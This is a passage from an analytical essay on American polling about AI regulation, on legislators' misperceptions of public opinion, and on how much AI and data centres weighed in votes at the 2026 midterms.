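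The Institute's summary of opinion on state laws depends on how it groups the answers. Half of voters said states should regulate AI until Congress passes a law, 20% said states should be free to set their own rules, and 16% said states should not regulate AI at all. The Institute adds the first two groups and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. A supporter of preemption could add the first and third and report that 66% want no state rules once Congress passes a law.

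The best figure in the survey is the 65% to 22% preference for required over voluntary review. Voluntary review was close to actual federal policy in June 2026, and the question described both options in plain terms. Voters had also just read two sets of arguments for and against testing. Support for required review was 70% among Democrats and 62% among Republicans, but only 50% among voters under 35.

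In 2023 the Institute had YouGov repeat a set of its questions word for word, and reports closely matching results. This suggests the panel was sound, but it doesn't test the questions, because any fault in the wording would appear in both polls. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that voters in January favored guardrails over no regulation by 81% to 8% in competitive House races and 81% to 6% in competitive Senate races, close to the national result in June. The answer is evidently stable, but the questions consistently leave out the drawbacks of guardrails.

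### Questions with a cost attached

Pollsters outside the safety movement have written some of the best questions about the tradeoffs of AI rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of respondents to a 2025 Gallup question chose to maintain safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% chose to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Even with each option's drawback stated, 79% of Republicans chose the rules. But Gallup didn't ask which rules they meant, and it asked about "maintaining" rules, which sounds more moderate than imposing new ones on an industry that had few.

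The Axios Harris poll offered the general public a similar choice. According to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% preferred speed even if it led to mistakes. "Get it right the first time" is an attractive phrase, and the question was about what companies should do, so the result doesn't show support for a law.

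Opponents of AI rules most often cite competition with China. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred caution to racing China, but a voter could choose caution and still believe that the US would keep its lead. In April 2026, Change Research, an American polling firm, made the trade-off explicit by asking 2,702 registered voters about stricter rules that might hand the lead in AI to China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority still wanted the rules, and that more Republicans supported them than opposed them.

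One reason may be that people like American leadership in AI but don't care much about it, so they could give it up without much regret. In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But when Pew Research Center (2026) asked how important it was for the country to lead, only around four in ten chose "extremely" or "very" important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all.

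The argument about China does have some effect. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked people the same question before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The share who wanted policies to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%. Even immediately after considering the threat, two thirds didn't choose that option.

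People are less certain when the question is about slowing AI down rather than regulating it. In a survey published by ITIF, the research firm Public First (2025) found Americans of both parties torn over whether slowing AI was possible, and whether it would be worth doing if China took the lead. ITIF's choice of questions deserves the same suspicion as the AI Policy Institute's, but the result fits with Change Research's. Rules may or may not help China, so a voter who wants them can assume the damage will be small, whereas slowing down gives up ground by definition unless China slows down too.

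Attitudes to international agreements are among the least stable in these polls. In the Gallup survey, 61% wanted the United States to develop AI with a large or small group of allies, and 14% wanted it to work alone. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, after reading arguments on both sides, 55% supported working with other countries on shared safety standards and 26% were opposed. In Fathom's poll, support was 47%, but it was 34% when the question mentioned ceding control. Most people like cooperation when it means working with allies, but a verified pause would require the United States to accept limits that it couldn't change by itself.

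All these questions describe losses to the country or to companies, such as slower breakthroughs or a smaller lead over China, which a voter can accept without noticing any change in her own life. It would be harder to accept that the AI tools she uses would cost more or stop improving, but the polls that advocates usually cite haven't asked a national sample about that. Fathom came closest by including costs to taxpayers and legal liability for companies. It reports that child safety, corporate accountability and verifiable standards were still the public's priorities across party lines.

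### Hearing both sides first

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tries to deal with non-attitudes by informing people before asking their opinion. Respondents read a short briefing on a proposal, judge how convincing they find arguments for and against it, and then say whether they support it. Experts from each side of the debate review the text so that it presents their side's strongest arguments.

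In the 2025 survey of 1,202 adults, 59% to 69% found the arguments against regulating AI convincing, including the argument that so much caution would hurt innovation, while 77% to 84% found the arguments for regulation convincing. At least a third of respondents must therefore have found arguments on both sides convincing, which may mean that they saw merit in each or that they tended to agree with whatever they read. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that when respondents then had to decide, 79% supported a compulsory government test before companies could put certain AI programs into use, compared with 81% in 2024.

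Among Republicans, 84% supported the test, as did 81% of Democrats. The 29-point gap between the parties in Quinnipiac's poll, which partly measured opinion of the Trump administration, shrinks to three points when people consider the measure by itself.

Stable totals are some evidence against non-attitudes, meaning answers from people with no real opinion. If most people had answered at random, the result would have been close to 50%, not about 80% both times. But a minority could still have answered at random. To detect them, researchers would have to question the same people again, as in the interviews that Converse studied.

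The Maryland results have other limits. The test applied to AI that makes decisions about people in areas such as health care, banking and hiring, so a respondent could support it without thinking about superintelligence. The program recruited respondents through opt-in panels, and its questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives a response rate of 7.9%. The weights ran from 0.13 to 2.36, so some people counted 18 times as much as others. One of the three panel suppliers, Cint, also supplied the AI Policy Institute, so the two surveys are less independent than they look.

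In 2026 the program surveyed 20,000 voters in 28 of the country's most competitive congressional districts. Colorado Politics' *Voters in Colorado’s 8th Congressional District back federal AI regulations* gives the results for one of them. In that district, 80% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans said new AI programs should pass a government-designed test before public release. The same shares wanted a new federal agency to monitor AI and enforce regulations, although majorities in other polls doubt the government can regulate AI properly.

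Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment instead of asking people whether they agreed with a statement. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary plans for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each plan aimed at either safety or innovation, gave authority to governments or technology firms, and worked nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, so the researchers could work out from many choices how much each one mattered.

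Plans aimed at safety were 12 points more likely to win than plans aimed at innovation, or roughly 56% against 44%. This gap understates the preference for safety because some choices were between two safety plans, one of which had to lose. If half the choices were between two safety plans, safety would beat innovation in about 62% of direct choices between them. That margin is much narrower than the 80% to 9% in the Gallup survey, but it is probably a better guide to how much safety matters to people when a bill also contains other provisions. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. They also preferred government authority to self-regulation by firms, but showed no clear preference between national and international rules.

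The experiment tested a general preference for safety. Every plan was some kind of regulation and none included a halt, so the result supports the case for binding standards more than the case for a pause.

### Which findings survive

In polls so far, a majority has supported binding rules even when people hear the objections first, when the question mentions slower development or losing the lead to China, and when the alternative is the current voluntary federal system. The majority also holds in polls that select respondents at random, such as those by Fox News. It ranges from about 60% to about 80%, and the lower figure is safer to quote to a legislator who will face an opposing campaign.

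Most people will accept a pause. Support has stayed between 49% and 69% since 2023, and opposition has never been above 25% in polls that asked about a pause alone. But a pause isn't the policy people would choose first, because about two thirds preferred standards when the AI Policy Institute offered both. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe, or should never be built, but that question concerned a more distant technology. To show that a pause is the public's first choice, advocates would need a split-ballot experiment that compares it with standards that might fail, and states the drawbacks of both.

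The weakest findings are on general opinions of AI, which differed by 39 points between two polls in 2023, and on support for international limits, which fell by 13 points when Fathom mentioned giving up control. The case for domestic rules doesn't depend on either, but Elmore's proposed worldwide pause does, because it requires people to prefer a halt over rules and to accept limits that their own government doesn't control.

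## Whether policymakers misjudge public opinion

Most Americans support binding rules on AI. Advocates often add that politicians underestimate that support, but few offer evidence beyond anecdotes such as Soares's dinner. Political scientists have studied the same question on other issues, but *Inaccurate Politicians*, by Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues, found only thirteen published studies in more than 50 years that compared politicians' beliefs about public opinion with actual public opinion.

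### How researchers measure the error

Researchers usually ask politicians what percentage of their constituents would agree with a statement, then compare each estimate with the public's responses to the same statement. A politician who guesses 60% when true support is 80% has underestimated it by 20 points. A cruder measure records only whether the politician correctly identified the majority's position.

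Public opinion is hard to measure district by district. *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) used a 2014 survey of 56,200 Americans, which is very large for a poll but includes only a handful of people in a typical state legislative district. The study handled this in two ways, which gave much the same answers. The first was to compare averages across all the districts where a politician had replied. The second, multilevel regression and poststratification, uses the whole survey to estimate how support varies with age, race, education, gender and place, then weights those estimates by the mix of people the census records in each district. For example, if 90% of graduates and 70% of everyone else support a policy, the estimate for a district where 40% of adults are graduates is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 70, or 78%.

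### American legislators and their staff

In October 2014, Broockman and Skovron surveyed candidates for state legislatures, including incumbents seeking re-election. About 1,800 replied, roughly a fifth of those invited. Each estimated support in their own district for a selection of policy statements.

| Statement | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
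| Require background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Allow same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Always allow abortion as a matter of choice | 55% | 46% |
| Grant legal status to undocumented immigrants who have worked and paid taxes | 46% | 37% |
| Let employers and insurers refuse to cover birth control on religious grounds | 44% | 47% |
| Let police question anyone they think is in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |

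In all seven errors, politicians thought their districts were more conservative than they were. Republicans made larger errors, but Democrats made them too, so wishful thinking can't be the whole explanation. The pattern held among incumbents, among candidates in very close races, and when Broockman and Skovron counted only the opinions of people who voted. They estimated that more than 70% of people in every district in the country supported background checks, but the average politician thought support fell just short of a majority.

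The politicians could tell a liberal district from a conservative one, and their estimates rose and fell with real opinion across districts, but they got the overall level wrong. Random mistakes would roughly cancel out across a legislature, but mistakes in the same direction don't.

Some of the error may arise because people who aren't sure of a percentage tend to guess near 50%. That would account for much of the error on background checks and police questioning, where the average estimates were within two points of 50%. It wouldn't explain why politicians put support for an assault rifle ban at 39% when 57% were in favour.

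Broockman and Skovron's preferred explanation is that politicians mistake the people they hear from for the public. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their US House representative's office. The gap remained in 2012 but was absent in earlier decades, when politicians' errors didn't show the same conservative lean. Broockman and Skovron expected the bias to shrink or reverse if the balance of activism changed, for example through protests against President Trump. Their data are more than a decade old, and the error may well have changed since.

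Senior congressional aides also misjudge public opinion, even though state legislators often have less staff and polling to draw on. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports an August 2016 survey of chiefs of staff and legislative directors, who advise members on how to vote. The survey covered five policies that Congress had recently considered. Among the aides, 91% underestimated their constituents' support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Even Republican aides who expected their boss to win the next election by only two points misjudged support for background checks by about 43 points.

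Only 101 aides took part, a response rate of 9.6%, and 54% of them worked for Democrats, compared with 43% of all senior aides. The sample is too small for precise estimates, but it is unlikely to explain errors this large. The estimates of district opinion are also unlikely to explain them, because on the climate question those estimates came within about seven points of independent local polls. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also checked whether aides had been thinking of their own party's voters instead of the whole district. In 18 follow-up interviews, nobody had read the question that way, and on climate the aides' guesses didn't match the views of their party's voters either.

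Aides' own opinions mattered more than long service in Congress or a tight race, neither of which made their estimates more accurate. On all five issues, aides who favoured a policy thought it had more support than aides who opposed it. The gap was 17 points on infrastructure spending and 36 on guns. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it.

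The aides who relied most on business and conservative groups, relative to unions and other mass membership groups, also made the largest errors. This correlation doesn't show that these groups caused the errors, so Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, aides imagined receiving letters about a bill. Those told that the letters came from employees of a large business thought them more representative of constituents than did those told that they came from ordinary constituents.

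The other was a list experiment, a method for asking about things people might not admit. Half the aides saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a union representative or an aide from the other party, and said how many had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year, without saying which. The other half saw the same list plus a group that had donated to their member's campaign. The averages were 2.84 and 3.30, and the difference of 0.45 implies that about 45% of aides had changed their thinking after talking to a donor. With so few aides, the standard error is 0.27, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to nearly everyone. An aide who learns something from a donor also hasn't necessarily misread her constituents. The letters experiment is more relevant because it shows how an office can mistake a company's views for those of its district.

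### Outside the United States

American politics might be unusual, with its weak parties, talk radio and expensive campaigns. To find out, Walgrave and colleagues interviewed 866 national and regional politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland in 2018 and 2019. An interviewer was present while the politicians answered, so staff could not help them. In every country except Switzerland, politicians estimated national or regional support for eight policies, and samples of the public gave their own opinions and estimated what other people thought.

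The politicians misjudged which side the majority was on 29% of the time. Of these mistakes, 70% concerned policies with a clear majority, where at least 60% of the public were on one side. About a fifth of the politicians did no better than random guessing.

They also missed the true percentage by an average of 17.6 points. To judge whether that is bad, it helps to know how a random guesser would do. If a share *s* of the public supports a policy, someone who picks any number from 0 to 100 at random will on average be wrong by

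50 × (*s*² + (1 − *s*)²)

points, which is 25 for an evenly divided public and 41 when 90% agree. For the policies in these interviews, it came to around 30. Politicians were much better than that, but ordinary citizens, who have no career riding on the answer, missed by 20.9. Years of meeting voters and reading polls had apparently bought the politicians about three points of accuracy. They were no better at judging the people who voted for their own party.

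Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023), in *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, used the same interviews to measure the direction of politicians' errors. On average, 81% of the politicians thought the public was more conservative than it was, from 64% in French-speaking Belgium to 92% in Canada, and the error was about as common on the left as on the right. The exception was immigration, on which Canadian and German politicians thought the public was more liberal than it was. The explanation given for the error in the United States, that conservative citizens are more likely than liberal ones to contact politicians, mostly didn't hold in these countries.

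### Whether the finding carries over to AI

These surveys covered subjects such as guns, wages, pensions and immigration, so applying them to AI is an extrapolation, but there is a reasonable case for it. Most congressional aides underestimated support for limits on carbon emissions, which resemble AI safety rules in that both restrict a powerful industry that lobbies against them. Advocates may therefore be right that policymakers also underestimate support for AI rules.

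Policymakers may not misjudge opinion on AI in the same way, because the error depends on the issue. Politicians in several countries overestimated how conservative voters were on issues where left and right had established positions. AI rules don't yet divide the parties as clearly, and Senators Hawley and Sanders both want more of them. The exception for immigration shows that the bias can disappear or reverse. The people who contact their representatives might also be different for AI. If most of them are worried about AI or angry about a data centre, an office that judges opinion by its mail could overestimate public hostility to AI.

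A politician could also be predicting future support rather than estimating what a poll would find today. She may put support for a testing law at 55% because she expects it to fall to that level once opponents have run advertisements. Walgrave and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking what a representative survey would find, and politicians still made large errors, so the objection doesn't invalidate the research. It is a stronger objection for AI than for guns, because many people have only begun to form opinions about AI and a campaign might change them.

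Even if the bias does extend to AI, it wouldn't matter equally for every policy. The median of the seven errors in Broockman and Skovron's table is nine points. About 79% of Americans backed a compulsory government test in the University of Maryland's survey, and 64% wanted a pause in the Future of Life Institute's. A politician who underestimated both by nine points would put them at 70% and 55%, both still majorities. With an error of 18 points, as on assault rifles, she would think that 61% wanted testing and only 46% wanted a pause. It would take an error like the 36-point one on background checks to hide the majority for testing. So misjudgment is more likely to be holding back a pause than a testing bill, although testing has the strongest support in advocates' polls.

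Politicians may also misjudge public opinion in both directions, depending on their own views. Alexander Furnas, a political scientist interviewed by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, studied unelected elites, including government officials, lobbyists and media figures. He found that they overestimate how much the public agrees with them, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. His interviewer pointed out, in the Niskanen Center's transcript, that this fits better with evidence that people's own opinions distort their estimates than with the idea of a general conservative bias. Furnas's result suggests that officials who dislike AI rules will underestimate public support for them, while officials who like the rules will overestimate it.

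### What officials think about AI

The best survey of American officials on AI covers the lowest tier of government and is now mainly of historical interest. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, with increases from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Hatz and colleagues do not attribute the rise to ChatGPT alone, since other things changed in the same year.

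In the two waves combined, 72% of respondents thought that rules to make sure deployed AI systems are safe, robust and fair would benefit the country, and 80% thought the same of stricter data privacy rules. Fewer supported auditing AI hiring systems for bias (52%), and 58% opposed a universal basic income. None of the policies with majority support would slow or halt the development of AI.

These officials' views on regulation were similar to the public's. In 2023, 74% of them supported it, and in early 2026, 65% and 74% of Americans told pollsters that the government was doing too little, though the questions were different. If officials tend to assume that voters agree with them, most of this group would have correctly expected voters to want rules.

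Hatz and colleagues didn't ask the officials to estimate public support, so this remains an inference, and a county commissioner in 2023 is a poor stand-in for a member of Congress in 2026. Many of the officials may also have had no idea what voters thought about AI. Of those surveyed, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years.

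Evidence from Congress is more recent but much weaker. HillFaith (2026), a Christian ministry that serves congressional aides, said in a press release that 57% of House and Senate staff surveyed by CNCT Capitol Pulse favoured a "reasonable combination" of federal and state AI regulation over a single federal mandate. The preference reportedly crossed party lines. HillFaith contrasted this with the White House's support for preemption, and said that up to three quarters of the public also opposed preemption in other polling.

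The release omits the sample size, the dates and the full question, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. The word "reasonable" also tends to attract support in surveys. An aide could want a combination of federal and state rules and still support a bill that overrides some state laws. HillFaith puts the average age of congressional aides at 27, so many of them probably have less influence over votes than the chiefs of staff whom Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues surveyed.

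The result suggests that many aides share the public's view on preemption, which fits the Senate's vote against the moratorium on state AI laws. But HillFaith reports only the aides' own preferences. To test the advocates' claim directly, researchers would have to ask aides what share of their constituents want testing before release, and what share want a pause, then compare the answers with district polls. This method has worked for guns and carbon emissions, and applying it to AI would take only a few extra questions.

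### Whether showing politicians the polls helps

Advocates who believe politicians have misread the public tend to send them polls. Two sets of field experiments have tested whether this works, with opposite results.

In 2008, the New Mexico legislature met in a special session to consider the governor's spending proposals, which included a one-time tax rebate. Butler and Nickerson, two political scientists, surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. Because they were chosen at random, the difference can be attributed to the survey results.

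The true effect could have been larger than the measured one. Some legislators who received no poll may have heard about one from a colleague and changed their votes too, which would narrow the gap between the groups. A 2014 reanalysis that allowed for this estimated the total effect at nearly twice the original size. But *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2016), a correction to that reanalysis, reported that a coding error had made some of the published results wrong, so the doubled figure is not reliable enough to quote.

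In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) tried the same idea on a national scale, inviting 2,346 state legislators to use an online dashboard that showed their constituents' views on issues such as abortion, immigration and the minimum wage. Despite repeated efforts to reach them, only 11% opened it in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second. Those who did were no better afterwards at estimating what their constituents wanted. In the first experiment, Democrats and legislators from wealthier districts were the most likely to open it.

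Two thirds of the legislators who answered a follow-up survey said that polling would make them more likely to follow their constituents' views than to try to change them. Yet few of the people invited to view a dashboard of voters' opinions had done so. Kalla and Porter suspect that elected officials may resist facts about their voters, but legislators may also have ignored a dull invitation from strangers, or glanced at the dashboard and forgotten it.

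Differences between the experiments may explain their different results. In Butler and Nickerson's New Mexico experiment, legislators received a figure for their own district on a proposal they were about to vote on and that few of them had campaigned on. Kalla and Porter's legislators had to look up figures themselves, on some of the most familiar disputes in American politics, with no particular vote coming up. Butler and Nickerson also measured votes, while Kalla and Porter measured beliefs, so even identical polls could have produced different findings.

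AI safety in 2026 is more like the New Mexico rebate in that most legislators haven't yet committed themselves, but the polls that advocates send them are more like the dashboard. Public Citizen's memo to lawmakers, for example, relied mostly on national surveys about many different uses of AI. A legislator can reply that her district is different. The University of Maryland's survey of 28 competitive congressional districts answers that objection, and would probably be more useful if it reached those 28 members in the week before a vote on a testing bill.

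### Reasons for inaction that don't involve a mistake

A poll can change a politician's vote only if she has misjudged what her voters want and would rather follow them. Many legislators may not meet both conditions.

Some policymakers know what the public wants but think it is bad policy. Political scientists call representatives who use their own judgment in this way trustees, and Walgrave and colleagues note that even trustees need to know public opinion so they can explain why they went against it. Adam Thal, interviewed alongside Furnas, found that politicians overestimate how many of their constituents are struggling financially, but that correcting the mistake doesn't change their opinions. Better polling also wouldn't address Senator Cruz's and J.D. Vance's objections to AI regulation, which don't depend on what voters think.

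A senator on the intelligence committee who worries about China may know that most voters care more about safety rules than about keeping the lead in AI, but discount their view because they haven't seen the intelligence she has. She may be wrong about China, but she would need evidence about Chinese AI to change her mind.

The influence of donors is harder to separate from misjudgment, because donors could either mislead policymakers about public opinion or give them a reason to ignore it. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which campaign contributions made it easier to meet senior congressional staff. AI companies and investors can use such meetings to persuade an aide that a bill would ruin local employers and that constituents would hate it. The aide would then misjudge public opinion, and a poll might correct her. Or she may know that voters like the bill and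 still advise her boss to oppose it to keep the contributions coming. Evidence of lobbying doesn't show which of these happened.

It is also unclear whether California's governor misjudged public opinion when he vetoed SB 1047. If he knew of the AI Policy Institute's poll showing strong support for the bill, or others like it, and believed them, he must have had other reasons for the veto. If he didn't believe them, he was treating a sponsor's figures as any cautious politician would.

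Finally, politicians may expect no penalty for going against the majority. Members of Congress in close races should have the strongest reason to know their constituents' views, but their aides were no more accurate about those views than the aides of members with safe seats. One possible explanation is that learning what voters think about a single policy rarely helps a candidate win. If so, a member could overlook majority support for AI rules, or notice it and vote the other way, with little effect on their chances of reelection.

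## How much AI weighs in people's votes

Whether voters punish a member of Congress for going against majority opinion on a policy depends on how many would change their vote over it and which side they are on.

Suppose that 70% of voters support an AI safety law and 20% oppose it. Suppose also that if a senator backs the law, 2% of its supporters will switch to her and 10% of its opponents will stop voting for her. She gains 1.4 percentage points (2% of 70) and loses 2.0 (10% of 20), so backing a law that voters favour by more than three to one lowers her vote share by 0.6 points.

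In general, if *s* is the share who support the law, *o* the share who oppose it, and *a* and *b* the fractions of each group who would switch, her vote changes by

*s* × *a* − *o* × *b*

Backing a measure loses votes whenever opponents are more than *s*/*o* times as likely to switch as supporters. For the invented law that ratio is 3.5. For a pause, which 51% supported and 25% opposed in the 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, it is only about 2, so a fairly small difference in intensity would make backing a pause lose votes. Small changes in switching rates can reverse the result. If 3% of the law's supporters switched instead of 2%, the senator would gain 2.1 points from them and end slightly ahead.

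No pollster seems to have measured *a* and *b* for an AI law. Pollsters measure salience less directly, and their figures for AI range from under 1% to over 80%, depending on how they ask.

### Measuring salience

The strictest test is to ask people to name the country's most important problem. Gallup does this every month, and respondents answer in their own words. They can name several problems, so the answers in Gallup (2026) add up to between 133% and 140%. Even so, in the seven monthly polls up to July 2026, the category that would include AI, "Advancement of computers/technology", reached 1% once and stayed below half a percent in the other six. On Gallup's running page for the question, at least a quarter of Americans named the government or poor leadership in each of seven polls.

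This question tends to understate concern about new issues. A paralegal who thinks she will lose her job to AI may answer "unemployment", and Gallup would presumably count her under unemployment rather than AI.

Small issues do badly in polls even when a list reminds people of them. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), voters picked the biggest issue facing the country from a list of 16. Cost of living came first with 29%, followed by political corruption (14%) and the state of democracy (13%). Seven issues received 81% of the choices, and the remaining 19% was split between the other nine and people who weren't sure. Many voters could still care a good deal about an issue that hardly anyone put first.

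AI was no higher a priority in Europe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

When pollsters ask about AI by itself, the figures are far higher. In a May 2026 Fox News poll (Fox News, 2026), 77% of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, but respondents did not have to say what Congress should put off to do so. Harbath reports in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of American voters think it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Few people would probably call such a plan unimportant, and some of the 81% may have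 cared only about job protection.

In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), registered voters rated 16 issues about a month before the midterms, and 44% said AI was very important to their vote. AI ranked 11th, just behind abortion (46%) and gun policy (45%) and just ahead of the size of the federal government (43%). The economy ranked first, at 84%. The 16 figures add up to 823%, so the average voter called about eight issues very important. The average issue scored 51%, seven points above AI.

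The parties' supporters also differ more on how important AI is to their vote than on most AI policy questions. Among supporters of Democratic candidates, 54% called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those who backed Republicans. In the University of Maryland's survey, the parties were only three points apart on compulsory testing. Republican members of Congress may therefore have voters who want much the same rules as Democrats' voters do, but who are less likely to base their vote on them.

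Slightly more people worry about AI than are ready to vote on it. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports that half of the 5,062 adults interviewed from 28 September to 4 October were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. About as many (48%) were very concerned about people being unable to find work, but more were very concerned about the price of gasoline and energy (74%) and the price of food and consumer goods (73%).

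### Imaginary candidates

Some pollsters try to measure voting more directly by describing a candidate and asking whether people would support him. Toscano and Stone (2026) did this in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* for the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank that has publicly warned against preemption. They surveyed almost 6,200 people, some in a national sample and the rest in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan.

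Toscano and Stone randomly assigned each respondent to hear about one of six versions of a candidate in their own district. The candidate was a Democrat or a Republican who wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children, limit state regulation of AI, or speed up permits for power plants that serve data centres. Each version's score was the share of people whom the position made more likely to support the candidate, minus the share whom it made less likely.

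Liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Republican voters nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who backed preemption, but those in Michigan and Louisiana turned against such candidates. Toscano and Stone sorted the states by Trump's share of the 2024 vote and found that Republican candidates who supported preemption did badly in the 17 most Republican states, even among Republican voters. Republican voters in the most Democratic states liked such candidates better. Faster power plant permits made little difference to Republicans, but Democrats strongly disliked them.

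Because respondents were randomly assigned the version they heard, the comparisons between positions are sound. A red-state Republican can reasonably conclude that preemption is a worse position for him than child safety. But the scores don't measure how many votes are at stake, and they almost certainly exaggerate the number.

Suppose 50 of 100 voters firmly support a candidate. When asked about a position she takes, 40 voters say it makes them more likely to vote for her, but 35 of them were already going to. Another 10 say it makes them less likely, but nine of them would never have voted for her. Her net score is +30, although the position can gain her at most five votes and lose her at most one. The question also tells people something few of them would otherwise know about a candidate, and leaves out nearly everything they would know, such as the candidate's record and views on abortion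 or taxes. People can also answer "more likely" just to show that they approve of the policy.

Toscano and Stone advise taking what people report about shifting their votes with "a grain of salt". Yet they conclude that Americans will vote for candidates who want to penalise AI companies for destructive uses of the technology, a claim their study's design can't establish.

The AI Policy Institute's 2024 question, in which 76% of voters preferred a local candidate who supported regulating AI, has the same weakness. In early 2026 the Institute polled the voters who matter most to politicians. *New Polling* (2026) covers 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts and 3,969 in eight states with competitive Senate races. In the Senate states, 55% were more concerned about AI's risks and 19% were more excited about its growth. These figures, like the 81% who wanted guardrails, show what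 voters in competitive races prefer, but not whether any of them would switch candidates over AI. Results for individual House districts are also imprecise, since with about 283 respondents per district the simple margin of error would be about six points.

### What voters said in November 2026

To study the midterm vote, the polling firm SSRS surveyed about 80,000 registered voters in all 50 states for the Associated Press and the main television networks, including CBS, CNN, Fox and NBC. The networks' reports largely describe this one survey, so agreement among them isn't independent confirmation. SSRS combined random and non-random samples, and the 0.6-point margin of error doesn't cover any bias in the non-random part.

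Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026), which carries the Associated Press's account, reports that about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's top issue and roughly three in ten named the state of democracy. Immigration and healthcare were far behind. Nearly six in ten voters also used their vote for Congress to express a view of President Trump, mostly opposition, so other issues were unlikely to decide their vote.

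SSRS also asked how much particular issues mattered to people's votes. Roughly half of voters said government corruption and the cost of living were "crucial". Fewer said the same of AI data centres, but CBS News reported that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters.

This is the best evidence so far that AI matters to people when they vote. Most voters gave a technology issue real weight in an election about prices and the president. But a major factor isn't necessarily a decisive one. A Democrat who cared intensely about data centres, for example, might have voted for the Democratic candidate anyway.

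| How the pollster asked | AI | Highest issue in the same question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the country's most important problem | 1% or less (all computer technology) | Government and poor leadership, 25% to 30% | Gallup |
| Rate how important each issue is to your vote | 44% very important | Economy, 84% | Pew Research Center |
| Say how much each issue affected your vote | Over half, a major factor (AI data centres) | Corruption and cost of living, each "crucial" to roughly half | CBS News, Boston 25 News |
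| Say how urgent AI regulation is | 77% extremely or very urgent | AI was the only issue in the question | Fox News |

The midterm question was about AI data centres, so it can't show how many voters cared about AI itself. A voter could oppose a data centre without wanting safety tests for the models that run in it.

Most opponents of data centers seem to object to the facilities themselves rather than to AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) is an article by survey researchers who asked 1,000 American adults in August 2026 to explain their opposition in their own words. Environmental damage was the most common reason, at 28%, while 15% mentioned noise and other harm to their quality of life, 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry, and 10% mentioned electricity and water bills. One person in the distrustful group wanted AI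 "proven safe" before large-scale deployment, which is close to what the safety movement asks for. It seems that many of the others would have objected to any large industrial plant.

Opinions about AI and data centres are somewhat connected. CBS News found that most voters expected AI to do more harm than good, and that these voters opposed a data centre in their community, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. Dislike of AI may make people oppose data centres, but people who face a new substation and a higher electricity bill may also come to resent AI for causing them.

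CBS News also reported that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area yet voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, one of the clearest signs of how little the issue changed votes. A month earlier, Pew Research Center had found that 44% of Republican candidates' supporters disliked leaders who backed local data centres, while only 14% liked them for it. Many people evidently voted for their candidate despite disliking something about them.

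Some evidence suggests that a few voters switched. In the August survey, 48% of data centre opponents planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican, and the researchers say opposition was still associated with Democratic voting after they controlled for party, ideology and demographics. In Ohio, according to CBS News (2026), data centres were an issue in the Senate campaign, and people who opposed having one in their community voted for the winning Democrat, Sherrod Brown. He also led among independents and people who rated the economy badly, so these groups may overlap with data centre opponents. Someone annoyed by high prices and by Trump could oppose data centres and vote Democratic without one causing the other. A stronger test would compare similar districts where only some of the Democratic candidates campaigned against data centres.

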